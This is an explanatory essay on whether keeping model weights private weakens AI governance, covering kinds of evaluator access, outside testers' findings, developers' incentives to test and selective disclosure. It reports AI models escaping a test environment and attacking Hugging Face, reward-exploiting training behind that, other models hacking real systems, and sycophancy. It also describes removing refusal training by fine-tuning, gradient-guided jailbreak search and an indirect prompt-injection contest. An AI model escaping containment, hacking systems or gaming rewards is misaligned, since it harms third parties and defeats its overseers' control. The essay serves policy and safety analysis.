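# Is it a governance weakness that only AI developers can access their models' weights?

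## Model weights and the kinds of access outsiders can have

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes more than a trillion. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. Frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability, mostly keep their weights to themselves. Outsiders use these closed models through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

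Critics consider this a governance weakness because a general-purpose model can go wrong in a hospital, a bank or a chemistry lab, and only the developer's staff can look inside it to find out how. Developers answer that thieves want the weights and that nobody can recall them once they are public. Much of this dispute depends on what "access" means, because outsiders could do most of their useful work with a model without having their own copy.

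### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long series of layers, where the computer multiplies them by the weights and combines the results. Researchers call the intermediate results activations. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. If z_i is the logit of token i, that token gets the probability

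p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. An ordinary user sees the tokens drawn and nothing else. Someone with the weights can watch every step of the calculation and interfere with any of them.

Filters are the most obvious difference. Developers often run separate programs, called safety classifiers, that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. These programs are not part of the weights, so a person with a private copy can run the model without them. Training puts the tendency to refuse dangerous requests into the weights themselves, but someone who holds the weights can remove it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on new examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites several studies in which a small number of harmful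 examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely. Evaluators also fine-tune models this way to learn what a malicious user could get out of them.

Holders can also compute gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a quantity would rise or fall as each of its inputs changes slightly. For example, it can indicate which changes to a prompt would raise the probability that a model starts to comply with a request it ought to refuse. An evaluator looking for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safety training) therefore need not rely on trial and error alone. This works very well with images, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Text has to change by whole words or parts of words, so the gradient is only a rough guide, and the evaluator still has to test the most promising substitutions.

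Developers also save checkpoints, which are versions of a model from different points in training. An evaluator with the checkpoints from before and after safety training can check whether a dangerous ability was removed or only hidden. Even people who download an open-weight model often can't make this comparison, because they get only the finished version.

### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues applied the software-testing terms "black box" and "white box" to AI. One of their examples, about sycophancy, helps to show what each kind of access is good for. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. An evaluator might want to know, for instance, whether a model changes its account of a tax reform to suit the user's politics.

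With **black-box access**, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. To test whether the model panders, she might ask it the same question a thousand times, posing as a conservative in half the conversations and as a liberal in the rest, and compare the replies. This tells her whether the model panders on those prompts, but not whether it panders on the practically endless supply of prompts that nobody has tried. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure, but Casper and colleagues point out that it cannot rule out failures without further assumptions. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, are hard to find this way for the same reason.

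**Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as output probabilities, or a limited ability to fine-tune. For example, the model might call the reform fair in both sets of conversations, but with a probability of 0.95 for one group and 0.80 for the other. An evaluator can read this gap directly from the probabilities instead of estimating it from repeated samples, as a black-box tester would have to. The probabilities don't show the cause of the gap, which might be the user's politics or some accident of the wording. Access to probabilities saves far more sampling when the event is rare. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so an evaluator can calculate that a particular harmful reply has a one-in-a-million chance. Without the probabilities, she would need about a million samples to see it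 once.

An evaluator who wants to find causes needs **white-box access**, the ability to examine and work on the model's weights, activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to read the user's politics off the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the information is probably not there for the model to use, which is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of sample replies. The example slightly overstates the method's usefulness, because a capable model will normally retain what a user told it two sentences earlier. The classifier will therefore normally succeed, and its success does not show that the model acts on the information. The evaluator can test that by altering the relevant activations and seeing whether the reply changes. But she cannot reliably learn from the model's internals how the tendency got there,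 or whether the developer already knew about it.

Those are matters for **outside-the-box access**, which covers training data, code, internal test results and conversations with staff. Records might show that the people whose judgments shaped the model came from one narrow group, or that an internal team reported the pandering months before release. Audits of widely used training datasets have found hateful material and child abuse imagery that earlier users of the data had overlooked. But records alone cannot establish how the finished model behaves, so someone also has to run it.

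Researchers draw the borders between these categories in different places. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that require white-box access or something close to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the evaluator also chooses the loss function, the formula that defines what the training rewards. It classifies access to checkpoints and versions without safety training as black-box if the evaluator can only query them. It also classifies access to the model's chain of thought, its written-out intermediate reasoning, as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as grey-box. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that evaluators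 had "grey-box access" unless it lists what the evaluators could do.

An evaluator can also have white-box access without having a copy of the weights. She can write code that the developer runs on its own servers, so that she gets the activations or gradients she asked for and the weights stay where they are. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and class it as very light grey-box access. In their comparison, though, it allows every test on the model that possessing the weights allows and rules out only copying the parameters, so for finding problems it belongs with white-box access. Some outputs that look harmless would let a patient user reconstruct the weights, and designing an interface that is both flexible and safe remains a research problem. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed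 model.

They also warn against treating one kind of access as a substitute for another. An evaluator with all the training data but only black-box access to the model may still miss a backdoor. An evaluator with extensive access but only a week to use it may also learn little, because new tests take time to design, run and repair.

### How closed release became usual

The turn towards closed release at the frontier is usually associated with GPT-3, which OpenAI offered in 2020 through a paid API and not as a download. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for its research. It also argued that a developer can restrict an API when harmful uses appear but cannot adjust access to a published model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked release methods on six levels from fully closed to fully open and noted that large companies kept their powerful systems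 towards the closed end. Open releases continued, from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and have stayed close behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with the best closed model of 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

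Other measures show similar lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. The lag is longer for hacking and other cyber skills, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lag behind the laboratories' internal models could well be greater. On these figures, an outsider who wants to examine the inside of a model as capable as today's best must wait roughly three to six months for a different model with open weights to match it.

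### Three things a developer can hold alone

A developer can release a model's weights, share information about the model, or let outsiders decide what to do when someone finds a problem, and it can do any one of these without the others. People who talk about "opening" a model tend to conflate the three.

Open-weight releases are the clearest case, because a person who downloads a typical open-weight model can examine every part of it and still not know what went into it or what its developer's own tests found. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, observed that downloadable models usually come with their weights and architecture while other components stay private. That has not changed much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that disclosed its training data in the way that the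 standard definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, separates open-weight models from fully open-source ones, such as the OLMo models, for which the research institute Ai2 also publishes data and code.

Developers can also give outsiders information without sharing the weights. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty things that a company could show an auditor, including model weights, system logs, board minutes, earlier compliance reviews and interviews with staff.

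The decision is the hardest of the three to share. If an outside toxicologist with full access discovers that a model gives real help to poisoners, the developer still chooses whether to retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or carry on. Once the weights are published, anyone with a copy can repair it, but nobody, including the developer, can repair or withdraw all the other copies. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, describe the earlier decision about who gets access as a choice of which groups may do what with which parts of a model. They doubt that companies have the incentives to make that choice responsibly when it conflicts with their duties to shareholders.

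### The criticism in five premises

The case against leaving access with developers alone appears in the literature in pieces. Put together as an argument it runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose model can cause harm in very many domains.
2. Its developer lacks expertise in some of them.
3. Its developer gains too little from looking for problems.
4. Outsiders with deeper access would find problems that otherwise go unnoticed.
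5. The gain from finding them outweighs the risks of giving access.
6. Therefore, it is a governance weakness that only the developer has access.

Brundage and colleagues offer versions of the premises about expertise and incentives. They argue that developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of what they build, that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and that a company racing to release a product has a conflict of interest when judging its safety. Casper and colleagues are the main source for the claim about deeper access. There is less to cite on whether the gains outweigh the risks, and Kembery and colleagues complain that most work on the subject relies on theoretical harms and benefits because so few data exist.

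The argument depends more on developers' lack of incentive than on their lack of expertise. A developer that had no toxicologists but had every reason to look for toxicological problems would hire some, or invite them in and give them whatever access they needed. Employing many toxicologists would not help if the developer had no reason to look. Expertise matters independently of incentive mainly when a company does not know which experts it is missing.

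Enormous numbers of people already test closed models through the ordinary public interface. If they find nearly everything that matters, keeping the weights private does little harm to safety, no matter how narrow the developer's expertise or how weak its motives. Critics of this practice therefore have to show that outsiders would find more with deeper access than they find now.

Whether the gains from outside access outweigh the risks depends on the kind of access. Publishing a model's weights exposes them to everyone permanently, whereas letting a few auditors run tests on the developer's own servers exposes them to hardly anyone. The argument might well succeed for supervised access and fail for publication. It also concerns only finding problems. None of its five premises addresses who decides what to do about them, so a developer could still receive an outsider's report and do nothing.

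## Whether one developer can find problems in every domain

In a talk called *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) argued that a general-purpose model has too many kinds of flaw for one team to cover. Critics who make this argument do not usually think the testers are bad at their jobs, and Longpre called the companies' internal teams "phenomenal". Some flaws are ordinary software vulnerabilities, but testers also have to consider children who use a chatbot for companionship, people who make deepfakes with it, and users who write in a language that nobody on the team speaks fluently. Longpre estimated in April 2025 that these systems had reached about a billion people. Those people include doctors and lawyers, who may notice problems that the developer's staff would not think to look for.

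Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a position paper with 34 authors from fields such as machine learning, law and security. They add that jailbreaks and other flaws can transfer between companies' systems, so a problem that one developer's testers overlook may also be present in its competitors' products. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that developers already put a lot of work into such flaws, but without regular reports from users they miss important ones and take longer to fix the rest.

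Brundage and colleagues worry about groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to silence their own doubts. Groupthink is harder for a company to fix than a gap in knowledge. If nobody on the staff speaks Khmer, the company can hire someone who does. Hiring does less to reduce groupthink, because the new employee joins the team that has the problem.

### How much another tester adds

A simple model helps to show when another tester is worth having. Suppose that several testers search independently, and that tester 1 finds a given flaw with probability p_1, tester 2 with probability p_2, and so on. The probability that all of them miss it is

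(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)...

If the developer finds a flaw with probability p and a newcomer independently finds it with probability q, the newcomer adds q(1 − p) to the chance that somebody finds it. The newcomer therefore adds the most in domains where she is likely to find flaws and the developer is likely to miss them.

In an invented example, a model has the same number of flaws in each of ten domains. The developer finds 90% of the flaws in the four domains it knows well and 20% in the other six, or 48% overall. It could get help from a second tester with the same strengths and weaknesses, or from three specialist groups that each cover two of the weak domains and find 80% of the flaws there. In the first three columns of figures, everyone searches independently, and in the last, the testers' finds overlap as much as possible.

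| Who searches | Four strong domains | Six weak domains | All ten domains | All ten, with the greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 90% | 20% | 48% | 48% |
| Developer and a similar second tester | 99% | 36% | 61% | 48% |
| Developer and three specialist groups | 90% | 84% | 86% | 84% |

The similar tester adds 13 percentage points and the specialists add 38. The developer would need six more teams like its own, all searching independently, to do as well as the specialists.

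Similar teams are unlikely to be that independent. Some flaws are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones. When difficulty varies, the chance that two equally good teams both miss a flaw is (1 − p)² plus the variance across flaws in the probability of finding them. Suppose that each team finds 65% of the easy flaws, which make up a quarter of the flaws in each weak domain, and 5% of the rest. Each team still finds 20% on average, but together they find 29% instead of 36%, and the total for all ten domains drops from 61% to 57%. If both teams miss exactly the same flaws, the second team adds nothing.

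Overlap between the specialists' findings and the developer's hardly changes the total. Even if the specialists rediscover everything the developer found in its weak domains, they still find 80% of the flaws there, and the total only falls from 86% to 84%. Their skill matters much more. If they found 30% of those flaws instead of 80%, the total would be 62%, about the same as with the similar tester. Deeper access would be valuable if specialists needed it to get from 30% to 80%.

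These figures are not based on data, because nobody knows how many flaws a real model has. Some domains are also more dangerous than others, so a developer that concentrated on the most dangerous could find 48% of the flaws and still prevent much more than 48% of the harm.

### Problems that outside specialists found

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that answers health questions and suggests how soon to see a doctor. Less than seven weeks later, clinicians in New York published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the feature's first independent safety evaluation. The clinicians used the public product, with no special access. They wrote 60 short cases from 21 areas of medicine and presented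 each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was.

ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, in 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies. Of these errors, 28 involved a worsening asthma attack and the other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The model's explanation in the asthma case included the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide, an early warning of respiratory failure, but then discounted it. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as strokes.

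The clinicians also found a fault in one of ChatGPT's safeguards, a banner with a link to a crisis line that can appear when users mention suicide. For one patient, who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results, which do not make such a patient any safer. Across 14 suicide-related cases, the banner appeared in only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did.

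An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but objected that the product was meant for conversations with follow-up questions, according to the news site Digital Health Insights. The clinicians had sent single messages and required one of four letters as the answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the 60 cases to six other models. In the original format, these models underestimated the urgency in 8 of 48 responses to the emergencies, always in the asthma case without test results. When the models answered in their own words, the rate rose to 50%, but every answer counted as an error still recommended care on the same day. The scoring put same-day care in the same category as waiting 24 to 48 hours.

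Specialists also disagree about what counts as an error. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a clinician about 15 disputed answers, the clinician's view of the right advice fell within the original study's accepted range for only six.

The figure of 33 in 64 is therefore a poor guide to how often real patients get dangerous advice. It comes from two illnesses and depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question. The fault in the banner is better established, because the clinicians used the same format with and without the laboratory results, so the format alone cannot explain the difference. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not test the product that shows the banner. In June, OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that a newer model was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care. The announcement does not mention the Mount Sinai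 study or the banner, so it does not show whether OpenAI fixed the fault.

A developer that tested its chatbot mainly with single prompts would miss problems that mental health specialists found in longer conversations. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of support for teenagers. Gülen (2025) reports in *Why your lonely teenager should never trust ChatGPT with their mental health* that the testers spent four months on the work and used the teenage versions and parental controls. The testers acknowledged that the companies had improved how the chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, and the answers in brief exchanges were often appropriate. In longer conversations, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025),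 the chatbots missed hints of illness and got distracted, and their safeguards weakened. There seems to be no public record of what the four companies changed in response.

Journalists at the *Guardian* did get a narrow fix from Google. In January 2026 they reported medical errors in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. One summary wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, and others gave misleading information about liver blood tests, according to KFF's news round-up *Abortion Pill Safety Decisions by FDA Were Science-Based, New JAMA Study Finds*. Google removed the summaries for the particular liver-test queries the journalists had given as examples. But slightly reworded queries could still produce them, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026).

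In child protection, the law has stopped even developers with excellent specialists from running some tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that it is illegal to create or possess sexual images of children for any purpose, so neither developers nor child-protection organisations could test directly whether a model would produce them. Most companies relied on indirect methods. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government announced powers to authorise developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to carry out this testing.

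None of these cases proves that the developer missed the problem. Outsiders can show that a released product has a fault, but they usually cannot tell whether an internal tester had already reported it. If OpenAI's staff knew about the banner and launched the product anyway, more expertise would not have helped.

### Contests and comparisons

Public contests bring in far more testers than a study of this kind. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one that UK AISI and several frontier developers sponsored. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI agent will read while it works for someone else. Over two weeks, 464 participants made 67,634 submissions against 13 models, of which 8,648, about one in eight, succeeded. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the successful attacks may exploit the same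 weakness, and the number of separate flaws is probably much smaller. The contest is good evidence that developers' own safety work leaves plenty for outsiders to find, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge of particular domains, because the participants' main skill was attacking models.

Local knowledge mattered more in Singapore. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a contest held in late 2024 by IMDA, a government agency, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. They invited 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. The organisers asked them to write as ordinary users rather than attackers. In half a day they submitted 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 as biased. A single prompt produced the bias in 86% of the accepted cases.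 An online round with 308 participants added another 1,887.

About 69% of the specialists' accepted finds were in regional languages and the rest were in English. This suggests that safety training carries over poorly from English, but IMDA acknowledges that the participants' fluency affected the figures. The models are also old. Three of the four had openly available weights, yet the specialists found these problems just by chatting with them.

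The language gap appeared again in a later contest, in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, when one simple question was enough in Khmer. This is only one comparison on one app, but a team without a Khmer speaker would struggle to find this kind of flaw.

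In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined what developers and outsiders had published about seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. They scored 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because a release report scored zero on every topic it left out, whereas the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of those topics. The scores also measure how much detail people published, which may differ from how many flaws they found.

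Reuel and colleagues also found that outsiders published almost nothing about the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, because the evidence is in the companies' records. Only 8% of the developers' own reports covered the subject. Access to the weights would not give outside experts, such as labour economists, the records they need to study it.

### Hired specialists, AI testers and the public interface

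Developers hire specialists too. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who had reviewed over 700,000 example responses by June 2026. It developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, its own test of medical answers, which includes emergency triage. A shortage of doctors is therefore unlikely to explain what the Mount Sinai clinicians found.

In the ten-domain example, it makes no difference who employs the three specialist groups, provided that they can search where they like and do not pick up the developer's blind spots. Groupthink could give them those blind spots, and their freedom to search depends on what the company asks them to do. OpenAI says the physicians in its network review example responses, point out failures and help write the grading criteria. Checking whether a crisis banner still appears when a patient mentions his blood tests is a different task,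 and someone has to think of it. This is partly why outsiders who choose their own tests are useful.

Insiders also have advantages because they built the system, can test it before release, and can see how people use it. OpenAI runs automatic monitors over health conversations and reported that the share of responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, a change no outside clinician could have measured.

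AI is also making it easier for a developer to search fields where it employs nobody, because a model can write and grade the tests. If this raised the developer's success rate in the six weak domains from 20% to 60%, it would find 72% of all the flaws by itself. The three specialist groups would then add 19 percentage points, half as many as before. But an AI tester may share the weaknesses of the model it is testing, especially if the same company trained both. A model with poor Khmer, for example, will write poor tests in Khmer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a model rewrite the 60 medical cases in a patient's voice. A physician checked the results and rejected eight because the model had changed the urgency or the content. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone who knows the subject still has to catch the rest.

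A weaker form of the argument from expertise still holds despite these objections. One developer's staff will probably leave gaps even if it includes many specialists, and outsiders who know a field and choose their own tests can fill some of them. This is a good reason to have outside testers but a much weaker reason to give them the weights, because the clinicians, journalists and contestants all found their problems through ordinary interfaces. We can't tell from these cases whether they would have found more with deeper access.

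Deeper access might have helped the Mount Sinai clinicians explain what they found. They could only suggest that the training data contained too few extreme cases, and they could not trace why laboratory results suppressed the banner. For the people who used ChatGPT Health in its first weeks, though, earlier testing would have mattered more. Government testers in Britain and the United States have examined some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems the testers found. With early access to the finished product, the clinicians could have run all 960 of their prompts before the launch without seeing the weights.

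## Whether developers have enough reason to look

The clinicians, journalists and contestants who found flaws in released products mostly used methods that the developers could have funded. A developer might still decide that such tests aren't worth the money, because it pays the whole cost of a test and of any delay, while much of the harm from a missed flaw is an externality, meaning that it falls on other people.

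### A test worth running that nobody runs

Suppose that a test costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of finding, in time to fix it, a flaw that would otherwise cause $200 million of harm. On average the test prevents $10 million of harm, five times what it costs. The company's own calculation depends on how much of the harm it would bear through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. If it would bear 10%, the test saves it only $1 million on average, so it skips the test. A company that cares only about money runs a test when

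s × p × H ≥ C,

where s is its share of the harm, p the chance of finding the flaw in time, H the harm and C the cost. Here the share has to be at least 20%.

Testing also takes time. If each day of delay costs the company $1 million in profit, a test that holds up the release for two days costs $4 million in all, including the test itself, and the company runs it only if it would bear at least 40% of the harm. An eight-day delay raises that share to 100%, and if the delay is any longer, the company will skip the test even if the courts make it pay for all the harm.

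A test that costs the company $11 million and prevents $10 million of harm may still be worth running. Many customers will buy from a competitor during the delay, and if most of the company's loss is the competitor's gain, the delay costs society much less than it costs the company. But people who would have used the model also lose something when it comes out late, and if the total cost to society is greater than the harm prevented, skipping the test might be the right decision for everyone.

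The company also has no financial reason to consider the benefits to its competitors' customers. Longpre and colleagues say that many jailbreaks work on several companies' products, so a company that pays to find one of these also protects its competitors' customers for free.

### Competition over release dates

Competition can stop companies from running tests that all of them would like to run. Suppose two companies would each bear 30% of the harm from their own products, so that the $2 million test saves each of them $3 million on average. If only one delays its release to test, it also loses $2 million in profit to the other. If both test, each ends up $1 million better off than if neither did. If only one tests, it ends up $1 million worse off and its competitor gains $2 million. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by skipping the test whatever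 the other does, although both would be better off if both tested than if neither did.

A careless company can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions. A rule that bound both companies would solve this problem, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues want most developers to take part in audits. They also describe how competition can put pressure on a company's own safety team to test less or to approve a model early so that it comes out on time.

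Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees say the company added no further protections. Months later, in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

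The reporters saw the emails, so this is good evidence that a deadline outweighed a warning. It does not show that closer monitoring would have prevented the attack.

It is harder to say whether competition has weakened safety work across the industry. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Competition is an obvious explanation, but a company might also drop a protocol because it did not work.

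### The legal risk of knowing

Lawsuits usually give a company more reason to look for flaws, because they make it pay for more of the harm. They can have the opposite effect if courts punish a company more severely for a flaw it knew about.

Suppose the flaw in the first example would cost $30 million to repair. If the company never tests and the flaw causes $200 million of harm, the company pays 10% of that, or $20 million. If it finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, its records will show that it knew, and a court might raise its share to 30%, or $60 million. It would therefore repair the flaw if it found it. The test has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, so the company would pay an average of $1.5 million for repairs if it tests and $1 million for harm if it doesn't. The company would turn down this test even if it were free, although the repair would prevent $200 million of harm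 for $30 million.

The problem arises only with flaws that the company would rather not fix. If the repair cost $10 million, the average repair bill would be $0.5 million and the company would accept a free test. Courts may also hold a company responsible for flaws it should have looked for, which gives it more reason to look.

Internal records matter to the people investigating OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena and that other states asked the company to preserve its documents. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus compares the case to the Ford Pinto scandal and predicts that the employees' warnings would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit and that punitive damages would be high. Neither the investigation nor the prediction shows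 that a developer has ever avoided a test for legal reasons, though a company that did so would be unlikely to write it down.

### Control over which results come out

A developer that can keep bad results private risks less by testing, so secrecy can encourage it to look for problems. But secrecy also protects the developer from customers and journalists who would press it to fix what it found, and makes the published results look better than the full set.

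In theory, customers could overcome this by treating silence as bad news, but only if they can tell whether a silent developer is hiding a result or never ran the test. If they can, and every developer with a good result published it, customers would assume that a silent developer had a bad one. Developers with mediocre results would then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for the worst.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers about why they evaluate their models' effects on society and what they report. One said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said companies avoided reporting their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are,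 but the published reports follow a similar pattern. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 3, OpenAI averaged 1.29 for reporting on sensitive content, such as hate speech, and 0.24 for reporting on the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Anthropic averaged 1.33 and 0 on the same topics.

Interviewees linked companies' focus on sensitive content with fear for their reputations, though one also said that such content is easier to measure than the other topics. Developers gave much more detail about energy use and emissions before the last months of 2023 than they have since. Difficulty is a poor explanation for that decline, because they already knew how to measure electricity use. Meta's reporting on bias also became vaguer between its early Llama models and the most recent release in the sample.

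Broader studies of disclosure also find large gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of the fall may come from changes in the method, since the researchers replaced many indicators, added new companies and collected the information themselves for six companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top. Companies that release weights were not necessarily open about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all developers of open models, averaged only 30.

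Companies published many evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviews 100 model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models. More than 90% covered technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

A more specific example concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examines the public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators. Among those with model cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and several other systems had no card. The researchers warn that a company may have safeguards it does not describe. The same caution applies to all these studies, because they count what companies publish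 and do not show which tests the companies ran.

An outside investigation can sometimes show what a company left out. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's did quote it. A reader with only OpenAI's report would have known much less about why the models acted as they did.

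### The record of drug companies

Brundage and colleagues observe that letting companies check their own work has had mixed results in many industries. The pharmaceutical industry is a useful comparison because drug companies run the trials of their own products and, in the United States, must give the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to trace 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, which the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the outcome look positive. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

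Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. AI developers publish on their own websites, so they can't attribute an unpublished result to a journal's rejection.

The comparison may make AI developers' position look better than it is. The law required drug companies to run trials before they could sell anything, so their main opportunity for bias was in what they published. An AI developer may also be free to skip the test, and no agency holds a complete file that later researchers could use to check its public claims. In another way, the comparison is too harsh on AI developers. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a drug trial, but anyone with a subscription can test a chatbot, and the Mount Sinai clinicians published their study of ChatGPT Health within seven weeks of its launch. A developer therefore has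 less chance of hiding faults that show up in ordinary use, though it can more easily hide what it learns about unreleased models or about behaviour that is hard to provoke through the public interface.

### What pushes companies to look

Developers do publish findings that damage them. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that its training might have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because models in one training run had sometimes been rewarded after exploiting parts of their environment in unintended ways. OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra. In the following weeks, according to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. However, OpenAI could hardly have kept an attack on another company secret, and Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures when the subject was already in the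 news.

Business customers probably also push companies towards openness. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank choosing a model can ask for documents before it signs a contract, which an individual subscriber can't. But none of the three companies was competing to build the most capable model, so they provide little evidence of how a developer racing to release one would behave.

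Insurance gives developers a direct financial reason to test their models thoroughly if insurers charge less to those that do. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance weakens the motive to test, because the insurer pays for the harm. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether, partly because they lack the data to price it.

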